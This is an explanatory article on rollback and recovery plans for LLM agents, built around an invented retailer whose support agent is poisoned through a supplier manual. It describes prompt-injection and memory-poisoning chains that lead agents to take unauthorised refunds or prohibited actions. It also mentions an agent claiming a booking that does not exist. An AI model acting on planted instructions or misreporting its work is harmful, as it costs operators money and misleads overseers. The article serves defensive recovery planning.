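# Rollback and recovery plans for LLM deployments

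## The parts of an LLM deployment that can need recovery

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. An LLM deployment runs such a model inside a larger application, such as a search assistant, a coding tool or a support desk. A deployment can go wrong when a new version of the model answers worse than the old one, a false document gets into the files the application draws its answers from, an access key leaks, or the application sends money to the wrong person. A rollback and recovery plan sets out how an organisation will stop the harm, which parts of the system it can return to an earlier recorded state, and what it will do about effects it cannot undo.

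The *operator* is the organisation that runs the application. The *provider* is the company that trains or serves the model. One company can be both, but many operators rent their model over the internet and never hold a copy of it.

The example throughout is an invented retailer whose customer-support agent runs on a rented model. (An *agent* is an LLM application that takes actions as well as answering questions.) The agent answers product questions from documents that suppliers send, remembers preferences customers have told it, and can issue refunds using a key to a payment company's systems. The documents, memories and refunds make recovery harder. If the application only answered questions from a fixed set of instructions, recovery would mean restoring the previous version.

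### What holds state

A system's state is whatever it keeps that affects what it does later. Six parts of the retailer's deployment hold state.

| Part | In the retailer's agent | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and serving settings | The numbers that training produced, plus settings such as the model version and the degree of randomness | The provider; the operator chooses the version and some settings |
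| System prompt and application code | Standing instructions ("offer a replacement before a refund") and the program that passes text between model, files and tools | The operator |
| Retrieval store | An index of supplier documents | The operator or the provider hosts it; suppliers write the contents |
| Persistent memory | Notes that the agent writes in one conversation and reads in later ones | The operator, or the provider where memory is a feature of its product |
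| Credentials | The key to the payment company's systems | The operator holds the key; the payment company issues it and can cancel it |
| Outside systems that tools change | Payments, order records, e-mails to customers | The retailer's other departments, the payment company, banks |

Retrieval supplies a model with text that was not in its training data, such as a supplier's new manual. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a page of its developer documentation, describes a common arrangement. The service cuts each file into chunks, turns each chunk into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and adds the results to an index. When a customer asks a question, the application searches the index for the chunks closest in meaning and places them in the prompt. The best match may share no words with the question, so the retailer cannot use a keyword search to find which conversations a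 given passage reached, and needs a log of what the application retrieved. The index may be on the retailer's own machines or with the provider, as in OpenAI's *File search*, a hosted tool that OpenAI manages.

Memory can be as simple as a directory of files, as in Anthropic's *Memory tool*. The model requests to view the directory before it starts a task, and to create, edit or delete files as it works. The operator's application carries out each request on storage that the operator controls. In Anthropic's worked example, which is close to the retailer's case, an agent reads stored files on service guidelines and refund policies before it helps with a customer's ticket. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) also describes systems in which a separate program watches the conversation and decides what to keep. That program may run after the conversation has moved on, in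 which case the memory can't be checked when the agent reads the text it came from.

The model can only request a refund. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model produces a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments, and ordinary code then runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation. This repeats until the model requests no more tools. The refund code belongs to the retailer, so the retailer can refuse a request, log it, or switch the tool off without changing the model. Some other tools, such as web search, run on the provider's servers, where the operator usually learns of an operation only after it has finished.

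A running agent also keeps shorter-lived data. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) distinguishes the working context, the text supplied to the model at a given moment, from the session history, the full transcript of one run. When the context grows too long, the application replaces older turns with a summary. The server that runs the model also caches intermediate calculations to avoid processing the same text twice. An operator could easily leave all of these off a backup list, but any of them can retain a bad passage after a clean-up.

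### From a document to a refund

Suppose that on 3 March someone with access to a supplier's shared folder writes into a blender manual that buyers of this brand get refunds without returning anything. The retailer's nightly import copies the manual into the retrieval store. On 10 March a customer asks about a noisy blender. The search returns the altered passage, and the agent answers from it and writes a note to memory that this customer gets refunds without returns. On 20 March the same customer writes in about a £180 coat. The agent reads its note, skips the return and requests a refund, which the payment company pays.

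The blender manual does not appear in the transcript of that last conversation, on 20 March. The transcript shows a customer, a note in memory and a refund that makes sense given the note.

Experiments have reproduced the steps in this chain. Pulipaka and colleagues used documents to plant false memories in assistants, then tested for the effects in new conversations that didn't include the document. Assistants differed widely in how readily they stored the memory. GPT-5.5 stored it in up to 99.8 per cent of attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored it in only 15 of the 200 cases that aimed at an agent's actions. The models differed less in how often they acted on a planted memory. Once a new conversation had brought it up, agents acted on it in 60 to 89 per cent of evaluations, depending on the model. This second result matters more for recovery, because a bad memory already in the store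 will probably take effect the next time it comes up, and the retailer can't count on the model to disregard it.

Shah and Kathrotia describe a longer chain of five steps. An agent reads a web page that contains a hidden instruction. The page is so large that the application has to summarise the context, and the summary drops one of the user's restrictions. Text from the page then enters memory, and a later session reads it and takes a prohibited action. Finally, the application rolls back the agent's working files, but the server keeps its cache from the bad session, so the recovery is incomplete.

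### The stages of incident response

Organisations already have a routine for computer emergencies. NIST, the US standards agency, used to divide it into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. The agency's current guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), rearranges the material under six broader functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond, recover) because incidents have become frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months, where it once took a day or two. The older names are still handier for following a single incident. Both the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry coalition CoSAI, and the *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute,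 adapt the routine to AI.

For the retailer, preparation means keeping dated copies of the prompt, documents and memories, logging what the agent reads and does, and deciding who may switch off the refund tool. Detection might come when someone in accounts notices refunds with no matching parcels. Containment stops further harm before anyone starts repairs, so the retailer disables refunds, and perhaps memory writing, while the agent keeps answering questions. Eradication removes the cause, which here includes the altered manual and the note about the customer. Recovery brings the refund tool back into service and deals with the lost money. Afterwards, the retailer investigates how the sentence got into the manual and why it wasn't caught during import.

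Several of these steps depend on other companies. The retailer cannot inspect the weights of a rented model or clear a cache on the provider's server, and only the payment company can revoke a key. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to state in the contract who is responsible for what, including whether a service provider may deactivate something on its own initiative to contain an incident. An operator who waits until an incident to raise the question will lose time.

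### Why a backup and a patch fall short

Conventional recovery relies heavily on restoring a backup from before the problem began and on finding and patching the defect in the code.

Patching works well when a fault repeats itself. As Microsoft's security team notes in a post on AI incidents, the same input used to produce the same bad output, so responders could replay the failure, fix it and show that it had gone. An LLM may give a harmful answer to a prompt one day and a harmless one the next. If the retailer's agent wrongly grants a refund in one conversation out of twenty, a run of ten test conversations will miss the fault about 60 per cent of the time, even if nothing has been fixed. Microsoft therefore recommends sustained testing and monitoring under varied conditions after each fix, rather than a single test pass.

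The code may also have no defect. The retailer's software fetched a relevant passage, saved a note and called a tool with valid arguments, all as its programmers intended, and the fault was a sentence of English. Database programmers faced a comparable problem in SQL injection, where an attacker passes off a command as data. Parameterised queries dependably prevent it by keeping commands and data apart whatever the input. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, an article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says this cure does not carry over to LLMs, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) and has no inherent distinction between data and instructions. Prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that a model will read, may therefore never be wholly preventable.

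The text doesn't have to look like an attack, either. Over 60 days of reviewing links in e-mail traffic, Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies that told people's AI assistants to remember a company as a trusted source, or something similar. These were real businesses promoting themselves, and they put the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, so the count measures attempts and gives little indication of how many memories were saved. But a malware scanner would find nothing to flag in such a prompt, and the line in the blender manual looks like an ordinary returns policy.

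It can be hard to choose which backup to restore. The retailer's backup from the night of 19 March contains the altered manual and the note about the customer. The backup from 2 March contains neither, but it also lacks every preference customers have mentioned and every genuine document suppliers have sent since then. At the start of the investigation, the retailer may not know that 3 March is the date that matters.

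Deleting the manual and the note by hand is more precise, if someone can find all the copies. Under OpenAI's default settings, the retrieval service cuts files into chunks of 800 tokens that overlap by 400, so most sentences in a long document appear in two chunks. Searches may also return a file for a short time after it is removed. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), a single memory can leave derivatives in conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, lessons the agent has drawn from experience and stores shared by several agents, and contamination can then reappear after a clean-up that seemed to work. The later the contamination is detected, the more copies there may be. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), a paper on removing content from agents while they run, reports that by the time a detector flags the content, the agent has usually worked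 it into its summaries, plans and cache, and has moved on.

The cache is the least visible part of a deployment that can need recovery. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of seven families of openly available models in which leftover cache from an abandoned line of work changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the discarded text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed all 25. They expect the problem mainly on servers that hold a session open across the abandoned work, and less on servers that reuse a cache only for exactly matching text, so an operator needs to know which kind it is renting.

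Replacing the model changes none of this. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that investigators record much more than the weights, including startup prompts, tool definitions, memory databases, retrieval indexes and summaries, because comparing weights alone can miss the most likely hiding places for a compromise. It also recommends rebuilding memories and indexes from records that show where each item came from, rather than restoring them whole as opaque databases. The retailer would need to keep the supplier's name and arrival date with every document, and the source conversation with every note, well before anything goes wrong.

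The retailer can't restore the £180 from a backup because the money is in the customer's bank account. Getting it back takes a new transaction, which is compensation. Restoration, an exact return to the earlier state, is no longer possible.

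## What it means to undo an action

People use "undo" for several different operations. If the retailer says it has "rolled back" its refund incident, it may have switched off the refund tool, restored an old copy of its documents or recovered its £180.

*Containment* stops further harm but repairs nothing, so the £180 stays in the customer's account. *Rollback* returns a component to an earlier recorded state, as when the retailer puts back the 2 March copy of its retrieval store. *Restoration* is a recovery that leaves the affected state exactly as it was before. It describes a result, which a rollback may not achieve. *Compensation* is a new action that makes up for an effect nobody can reverse exactly.

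Research on agents often groups different kinds of undoing together. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep state between sessions, found that only 27 of 435 works offer any rollback mechanism. Those 27 include mechanisms for reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished job and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. The last kind is the rarest.

### Making good an action after others have relied on it

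The exact meaning of compensation comes from database research. A *transaction* is a group of changes that a database carries out completely or not at all. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting long transactions into shorter ones, with compensating transactions to run if the series stops partway. According to *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990), a compensating transaction must cancel the original action in substance while leaving intact what other people have done since. For example, a shop that takes back goods may give a refund or store credit. It must also decide whether to cancel its restocking order with the supplier and whether to keep the customer on its mailing list. If nobody has read the changed data yet, compensation is the same as an ordinary undo.

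Korth and colleagues also define a stricter standard. A compensation is *sound* if it leaves the system in the state that others' actions would have produced, from the same starting state, if the mistaken action had never occurred. No direct effects of the mistake remain, and neither do indirect effects from how others responded to it.

In an airline example from Korth and colleagues, a flight has 100 seats, 95 of them reserved, and the airline has rejected 10 requests. A booking for 5 seats fills the plane, so the system rejects a later request from a party of 3, raising the count of rejections to 11. Cancelling the booking brings reservations back to 95. Without the booking, the party of 3 would have got its seats, leaving 98 reservations and 10 rejections. The cancellation is therefore not sound, although Korth and colleagues consider the outcome acceptable.

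Compensation is sound when other people's steps involve no decisions and could come before or after the compensating steps with the same result. If a mistake adds 2 to a total and someone else then adds 7, subtracting 2 still corrects the total. Compensation fell short in the airline case because a decision depended on whether there was room. Nearly all of an LLM agent's decisions depend on what it has just read, so its operator should rarely expect compensation to remove every indirect effect.

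### Three hard cases

Suppose the retailer's agent replies to a customer on a public review site and includes the customer's home address. Deleting the reply rolls the page back to its earlier contents and contains the harm, because no new readers will see the address. It isn't restoration, since the people who have already read the address still know it. The retailer can apologise or offer the customer something, which would be rather weak compensation.

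Brown and Patterson (2003) dealt with a milder version of this problem in *Undo for Operators*. They built an e-mail server that an administrator could rewind, repair and run forward again. A repair, such as fixing a spam filter, could alter or remove messages that users had already read. When this happened, the system put an apology and explanation in the user's mailbox.

Their server also kept some effects reversible for longer by delaying them. When it could not deliver a message, it notified the sender that it would keep trying, and typically held back the final failure notice for four hours. That gave the administrator time to correct a wrong setting. After the final notice went out, the system would no longer deliver the message, because it could not determine what the sender had done in response.

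Payments are a second hard case. Suppose the agent charges a customer twice and the retailer refunds the extra charge. According to *Refund and cancel payments*, documentation from the payment company Stripe, the customer sees the credit about 5 to 10 business days later, and the retailer does not get back the processing fee on the original charge. This refund is compensation, because the customer went without the money for a while and the retailer lost the fee. If the retailer acts soon after the charge, the refund may go through as a *reversal*. This comes much closer to restoration, because the charge disappears from the customer's statement and no separate credit appears.

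The wrongly granted £180 refund is harder to undo because the money has gone to the customer. Stripe lets a merchant cancel some card refunds for a short time, but only through its web dashboard, so the agent could not cancel the refund with the API key it used to issue it. Once that time has passed, the retailer has to ask the customer to return the money.

The last case is a database table that the agent creates by mistake. A colleague takes the table for a real one and enters a row in it. The obvious way to undo the mistake is to drop (delete) the table. This restores the database's earlier state exactly, but it also destroys the colleague's row, which was never part of the agent's change. Creating the table still counts as reversible in classical planning theory, which, as *POLAR* (2026) summarises it, calls an action reversible if some sequence of actions restores the initial state.

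### What exact restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration:

1. Someone has recorded the prior state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The *principal*, the party whose authority the agent uses, can already write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

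Suppose the agent overwrites a customer's delivery preference. The retailer can restore the old preference exactly if it kept a copy and no parcel has been sent using the new one. It cannot undo the £180 refund, because it has no authority to change the customer's bank account. Nor can it undo the change to the blender manual. It can put back the supplier's original text, but customers have already read answers based on the false version.

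A definition of exact restoration must also specify which parts of the system's state have to match. Waghmare and Sufi ran experiments on Git, which keeps successive versions of a project's files, and SQLite, a small database. For SQLite, they compared the tables and their rows but ignored how the database arranges them on disk. Without such a limit, hardly anything would count as restored, because almost any computer operation leaves a trace in a log or timestamp.

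They sort tool calls into five Reversibility Classes, which run from R0 to R4. The last column below applies the classes to the retailer.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Tool in the experiments | In the retailer's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing; the call changes no outside state | Act alone | Show the changes waiting for the next saved version in Git | Search the product documents |
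| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify | Save a version in Git (a *commit*) | Change a stored preference after copying the old note |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited and predictable cost, that reaches a state the principal accepts as equivalent | Ask, or spend from an approved budget | Create a database table | Charge a card, which the retailer can refund at the price of a fee |
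| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort; includes changes to access and credentials | Ask every time | Clear Git's list of changes for the next commit | Refund the wrong customer |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing suffices; includes disclosure and unrecoverable destruction | Never act alone | Run a query that changes database rows | E-mail one customer's address to another |

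A call takes the class of its worst effect, and a call to a tool that the system doesn't recognise counts as R4. An operator can lower the class of some calls by saving the prior state first, but nothing lowers the class of a disclosure. If the system cannot confirm that the saved copy exists, the call returns to its original class.

Other classifications treat some actions differently, most visibly messages. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a system for agents that operate ordinary apps, counts a mistaken notification as compensable because a cancellation message can follow it. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even when the sender can delete the message. Both rules probably give too little weight to the content. A second e-mail can correct a wrong delivery date, but it can't undo the disclosure of someone's address to a stranger. An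 operator that wants a single rule for all outgoing messages should use the stricter one.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) says that an agent's context can always be rolled back by cutting off the later text, while rollback in the outside world depends on the action. "Always" is too strong, because in the cache audit that Shah and Kathrotia cite, discarded text continued to affect decisions. *Revisable by Design* also proposes a "reversibility ratio" for each task, which is determined by the tools in use and known before the run begins. The recovery experiments are evidence against this idea, because whether the same tool call was recoverable depended on what happened afterwards.

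### Undoing a mistake without erasing later work

Korth and colleagues give a rule for undoing a mistaken action after others have worked on the data. If only the mistaken action changed a value, the value goes back to what it was. If only other people changed it, it stays as they left it. If both changed it, it should end up reflecting only the other people's changes.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of recovering a text file after an agent's edit. The first restores the whole saved copy. The second does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a *three-way merge*, compares the file before the edit, just after it and now to identify the agent's changes, and removes only those.

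They tested each method in four situations on four versions of the file, which differed in character set and line endings, for 48 observations in all. The four versions behaved identically every time.

| After the agent's edit | Put back the saved copy | Put it back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
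| Someone edits another paragraph | Later edit lost | Later edit safe, mistake remains | Mistake removed, later edit safe |
| Someone edits the same line | Later edit lost | Later edit safe, mistake remains | Later edit safe, mistake remains |

In the fourth situation no saved copy was available, and the system withheld the agent's edit altogether.

Restoring the saved copy destroyed someone's work in every test where there was any to lose. The cautious method never destroyed work, but it also never removed the mistake once anybody else had edited the file. Only the merge removed the mistake and kept other people's work, and when the edits overlapped, it stopped and left the decision to a person. These tests were small and hand-picked, and in each one the edits came one after another. Waghmare and Sufi did not test recovery while someone is writing to the file, a situation that seems likely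 enough on a busy shared document.

The Git and SQLite experiments used six real tools in 16 scenarios, each with two sample texts, for 32 observations. A complete repeat gave identical results. In ordinary cases, undoing a commit restored Git's measured state and dropping a new table restored the database, but the exceptions are more useful for writing a recovery plan.

One exception is a *merge*, in which Git combines two lines of work. During a merge, Git keeps marker files that record what it is combining. If the agent commits during the merge and someone then runs the documented undo, the undo restores the files and the project's latest version to what they were, but not the markers. This happened with both sample texts. The project looks untouched, but Git no longer has a record that a merge was under way, so the next commit will not record the link to the other line of work.

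A worse exception occurred when a human contributor committed after the agent. The undo command removes the latest commit, so it removed the contributor's and left the agent's mistake in place. The contributor's file was still on disk, so the work was recoverable. A check prevented this error by refusing to run the undo unless the agent's commit was still the latest.

In one scenario, SQLite left an empty internal table behind after recovery. SQLite creates this table to store the last row number when another table numbers its rows automatically, and dropping the numbered table does not remove it. Few users would mind, but the database is not exactly as it was before, so creating a table belongs in R2, not R1. When someone had added a row before the recovery, dropping the table erased that row in both trials, even though the database then matched its original state. Here too, a check before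 the drop blocked it and preserved the row.

SQLite's ROLLBACK command did not undo the agent's updates, because the tool had already made them permanent by the time it returned. A conditional update worked, such as "set the price back to £10, but only if it is still £12". This restored the old value when nobody else had changed that row, and it left other people's changes to other rows alone. When someone had changed the same row, the condition failed and the later value survived.

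Some of this variation comes from software that the operator doesn't control. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held unsaved text and tried to recover it. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. None of the three browsers restored text in an editor with formatting. A label on the "close tab" tool can't capture this, because the result depends on the page and the browser.

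Restoring a whole system, as with the retailer's 2 March backup, puts much more of the work done since the backup at risk. Brown and Patterson avoided this kind of loss by recording users' requests to the e-mail server separately from what the server did in response. After rewinding the storage and fixing the fault, they ran the recorded requests again on the repaired system, which restored the mail that had arrived in the meantime and processed it with the corrected settings. If a user had deleted a message after reading it, and the repair changed that message, the system would typically cancel the deletion and tell the user, since the user's reason for deleting it might no longer apply. This method works only if the requests have been recorded from the start.

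### How far to trust a label

Software that connects an agent to its tools already has some information about risk. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used standard for such connections, describes four yes-or-no hints that a tool can carry: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. No hint covers whether anyone can undo the call. The hints may also be false, since a tool marked read-only can still delete files, so programs that follow the standard are meant to distrust hints from unfamiliar sources.

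Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 sources that use this standard. They put 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4, so they labelled more than half of the 203 tools that change anything as irreversible. For 481 of the tools, they could also derive a class from the hints, and it differed from their own label in 118 cases. No combination of hints yields R2, so an action that a refund could remedy is classed as either harmless or dangerous. If an operator requires approval from R2 upwards, relying on the hints would skip approval for 20 tools that need it under the registry and require approval for 41 that do not.

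The registry is a poor guide to how often agents do irreversible things, because it counts each tool once regardless of how often it is used. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used Claude to label 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and estimated that 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, were irreversible actions, such as e-mailing a customer. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where most work is done in files, so the share for a customer-support agent is probably higher.

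The registry's labels are also only drafts, which Waghmare and Sufi made with AI assistance. Sufi checked 150 tools and gave a class to 148, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed. Only 75 of his ratings matched the draft, while 67 were higher and six were lower. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this was not an independent check, since Sufi is a co-author and worked from AI suggestions. Nobody else has rated the tools.

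Agreement also varied widely by class, which the overall match rate does not show. The review mostly agreed with the draft at the ends of the scale, on 28 of 34 tools in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4. But it kept only one of the 31 tools in R1 and moved the other 30 to stricter classes. The reasons included different assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it. These moves matter because R1 is the class that lets an agent change something without asking. On this evidence, an operator can use the registry to identify tools that only read, but should test any claim that an action is restorable before relying on it.

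Waghmare and Sufi also worked out how often a policy based on the classes would have paused for approval in 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 949 of the runs, someone had planted malicious instructions for the agent to find. The policy included a guard that treats sending data out as R4 once the agent has read any data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They compared the policy with a simpler rule that asks for approval before any action other than a read.

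The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those the success could be traced to a particular call. The guard would have paused that call in all 29 runs, while the simpler rule would have paused it in 18. The guard catches the other 11 only because it treats an ordinary visit to a web page as a possible way for data to leak out.

The guard did not reduce approval requests in this test, as had been hoped. Across 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have triggered 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. In the 456 simulated retail conversations, each would have triggered 776, or about 1.7 per conversation. Saving copies of files beforehand removed just one request from the harmless runs. Nobody reran the agent, so it is unknown what it would have done after a refusal. The classes may still help an operator decide what to save and what to forbid.

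### "There is an undo command"

Waghmare and Sufi warn against treating the existence of an undo command as sufficient grounds for letting an agent act alone. Written out in full, the argument they reject goes like this:

1. The system has a command that undoes this action.
2. Running that command later will put everything back as it was.
3. If everything can go back as it was, nobody needs to approve the action first.
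4. So the agent may act alone.

The short version, "there is an undo command, so the agent may act alone", omits premises 2 and 3. The full argument fails at premise 2, while premise 1 is often true and easy to check.

Undoing an action can fail because nobody saved the earlier state. Claude Code, a coding agent, has a rewind command that restores files from automatic snapshots. According to Anthropic's documentation, the command does not undo changes the agent made through shell commands, or most edits by the helper agents it starts. An operator who has seen the command work on an ordinary edit could easily assume that it covers these changes too. By default, the snapshots are also deleted about 30 days after the session last saved one.

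A complete snapshot doesn't make premise 2 true either. The rollback command may need someone else's authority, as recovering a refund late does. It may remove a colleague's commit and leave the agent's. And if an outsider has read the message or spent the money, no command inside the retailer's systems will undo that. *Task-State Governance* proposes a rollback screen that lists the steps it would restore and marks the effects it cannot repair, which at least keeps the user from believing premise 2.

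Premise 3 is also weaker than it looks. Waghmare and Sufi point out that an action can do serious harm before anyone remedies it. If the agent charges a customer twice, the customer may miss a rent payment while waiting a week for the refund.

The argument is sound only if, besides an undo command, there is a saved copy of the state, the authority to write it back, a tested recovery procedure, protection for later work, and good reason to think that nothing irreversible has happened outside the system. The possible harm before the action is undone must also be small. The retailer could meet these conditions for changes to a customer's stored preferences if it copies the old note first, checks for later edits before restoring it, and holds any parcel until the change is confirmed. It could not meet them for refunds, however good its backups are.

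## Choosing a state to return to and testing that it is clean

Before rolling anything back, the retailer has to choose a *restore point*, the saved state it will return to. A copy's age is poor evidence that it is clean. A false passage about a product that few people own could sit in the retrieval store for months before a customer asked about the product, and every copy made in those months would contain the passage. A restore point is *known-good* only if there is evidence that it predates the fault or excludes it.

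### Dating the fault

NIST's *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (2016) describes a hypothetical data breach in which investigators compile a timeline of the attack and the recovery team uses it to decide when the data was last good. In the guide's ransomware example, the team selects backups based on the time of infection, then checks them because ransomware can spread to backups too. As a general rule, Nelson and colleagues recommend checking any backup for signs of compromise and file corruption before restoring from it.

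The retailer can search its nightly copies for the no-returns sentence in the altered blender manual. If the sentence is missing from the copy of 2 March and present in the next night's, it was added on the 3rd. When there are many copies, the retailer can check the middle one, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. This finds the date among 256 copies in eight checks.

The search dates only one sentence and would miss any earlier change the intruder made in different words. The retailer therefore also needs to know how long the intruder had access to the supplier's folder. If the folder's login records show a strange login on 27 February, the 2 March copy is no longer known-good, at least for that supplier's documents.

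NIST's guide recommends that, before the main recovery work starts, investigators establish roughly what the attacker was after and, with high confidence, how the attacker keeps access. If the retailer doesn't find out how the attacker keeps access, it could restore a clean store and import the altered manual again the same night.

### How much data and time the retailer can lose

The *recovery point objective* is how much recent data an organisation can accept losing, usually stated as a length of time. The *recovery time objective* is how long recovery may take. Nightly backups meet a recovery point objective of 24 hours when a disk fails, because the failure is obvious and last night's copy is good.

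Nightly copies limit the loss from a disk failure to a day's data, but recovering from poisoned data can mean returning to an older copy. Suppose an attacker starts planting false notes in an agent's persistent memory just after the nightly copy of 31 May, and nobody notices for nine days. If the agent saves 400 legitimate notes a day, returning to the 31 May copy, the last clean one, loses 9 × 400 = 3,600 good notes, whereas a disk failure would lose at most 400.

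Every copy from those nine days contains false notes, so hourly backups would not have helped. Noticing the fault after two days would have cut the loss to 800. The retailer also has to keep copies for longer than a fault is likely to go unnoticed. If it kept only the last seven nightly copies, none would be clean.

The recovery time objective has to include time for investigating and testing as well as copying files. The retailer needs to have rehearsed a restore to know whether four hours is realistic. NIST's guide recommends that a recovery plan include approved workarounds in case a system misses its objective. Here, the agent could keep answering product questions with memory switched off while staff handle refunds.

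### Full rollback, selective removal and reapplying recent writes

The retailer can deal with the June incident in three ways.

| Method | Good notes lost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full rollback to the 31 May copy | 3,600 | Customers have to repeat themselves, and the agent lacks recent facts |
| Selective removal of the false notes | None, if the retailer deletes only false notes | A false note that nobody identifies stays in use |
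| Restore the 31 May copy, then reapply later notes that pass a screen | Those that the screen wrongly rejects | A false note that passes the screen comes back, and screening takes time |

Suppose the attacker planted ten false notes among the retailer's 3,600, and an automatic screen catches each false note 95 per cent of the time and wrongly flags 2 per cent of good ones. The screen would flag about 72 good notes, which a person could check in under an hour. But if the misses are independent, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one false note gets through. Reading all 3,600 notes at 30 seconds each would take a person 30 hours.

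The retailer could use the same screen for selective removal, and if it clearly passed or failed every note, both methods would leave the same notes in use. They differ on doubtful notes, which selective removal keeps in use until someone finds fault with them and reapplying leaves out until they pass. Reapplying also rebuilds summaries and other material that the application derived from the notes, whereas simply deleting a note leaves that material unchanged.

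Like Brown and Patterson's e-mail server, this method needs a separate record of the writes, including deletions. Otherwise, if a customer asked the retailer on 4 June to erase their details, restoring the 31 May copy would bring those details back.

Nelson and colleagues advise choosing recovery actions based on their speed, precision and reliability, for example when deciding whether to restore all files or only the affected ones. Full rollback suits parts that rarely change, such as the system prompt, and data that is easy to obtain again, such as product manuals. It is also the right choice when an attacker had such wide access that nobody can list the affected records. Selective removal makes sense when provenance records tie every bad entry to one account or document, and a missed entry could do little damage.

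For the June incident, the best choice is to restore the 31 May copy and reapply the later notes, because the notes are worth keeping and a false one could cost money. The retailer can put the copy into service once it passes its checks and add the later notes back as they pass theirs, so this needn't delay reopening by 30 hours.

### Making sure the restored parts match

Parts that are clean individually may still not work together. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines an agent as the combination of its prompt, its tools, its model (including version and settings) and the logic that controls its steps. A restore point should record all of these together, along with the retrieval store and the memory, which the definition leaves out.

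The most easily overlooked match is between an index and its embedding model, the program that turns text into lists of numbers. Two embedding models give the same sentence unrelated numbers, so a search works only if the same model processed both the question and the index. Suppose the retailer restores its March index but has since changed embedding models. If the new model's lists have a different length, the search fails with an error and someone notices. If the length is the same, the search returns more or less arbitrary passages without an error.

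The retailer can fix this by restoring the old embedding model or by running the documents through the new one. The second option requires the original text, so backing up the index alone is risky. CoSAI recommends keeping secure backups of models and embeddings, and rebuilding the embeddings after removing poisoned data.

Prompts also depend on the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes teams tuning their prompts when they adopt a new model, so a prompt from March may work poorly with a model from June. An old prompt may also name a tool that the programmers have since renamed or removed.

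NIST's guide advises organisations to map dependencies in advance and to restore a system only after restoring the systems it relies on. The map should include informal links, such as someone copying results from one system into another by hand. If the retailer's staff pasted the agent's answers into a help page that the nightly import then read, a false refund policy could get back into a clean retrieval store.

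According to *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026), changing the model, prompt, settings, surrounding code or tools can make an LLM application worse. A rollback changes at least one of these, so it needs testing even if every restored part is clean.

### Testing a system whose answers vary

The obvious test is to replay the inputs that caused the failure. The retailer would rerun the conversation about the £180 coat on the repaired system, with a dummy refund tool, and see whether the agent asks for the coat back. This requires the customer's messages, the notes and passages the model received, its tool results, and the model version and settings.

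Even with all of these, the agent may respond differently. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that reproducing a failure requires controlling the random elements of a run, or at least logging them, and that current testing frameworks offer limited support for this. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains that output can still vary when the model always chooses the most likely token, because the software and hardware that run it can also affect the output. CoSAI advises keeping the raw outputs from an incident because they may be impossible to recreate.

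The retailer should first run the replay on an isolated copy of the damaged system. If the wrong refund appears in 12 of 20 runs there and in none of 20 after the repair, the repair has almost certainly changed something. A rarer fault needs more runs, because a short series of clean runs can easily be luck.

Replay tests only the known failure. To find out whether the rollback broke anything else, the retailer needs a *regression suite*, a fixed set of cases that the system should keep passing. The suite needs to check for consistent behaviour, as *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) recommends, because comparing answers word for word isn't enough. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) says that tests of an application in production need to cover retrieval and tool use as well as the model's answers.

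Anthropic distinguishes an agent's transcript from the outcome, because an agent may tell a customer that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. In Anthropic's example of a refund test, automatic checks confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than 100 and sent the customer a confirmation, and then that the refund went through. The retailer would also check for a matching return. Its tests should include customers who deserve a refund, because otherwise an agent that refused everyone would pass.

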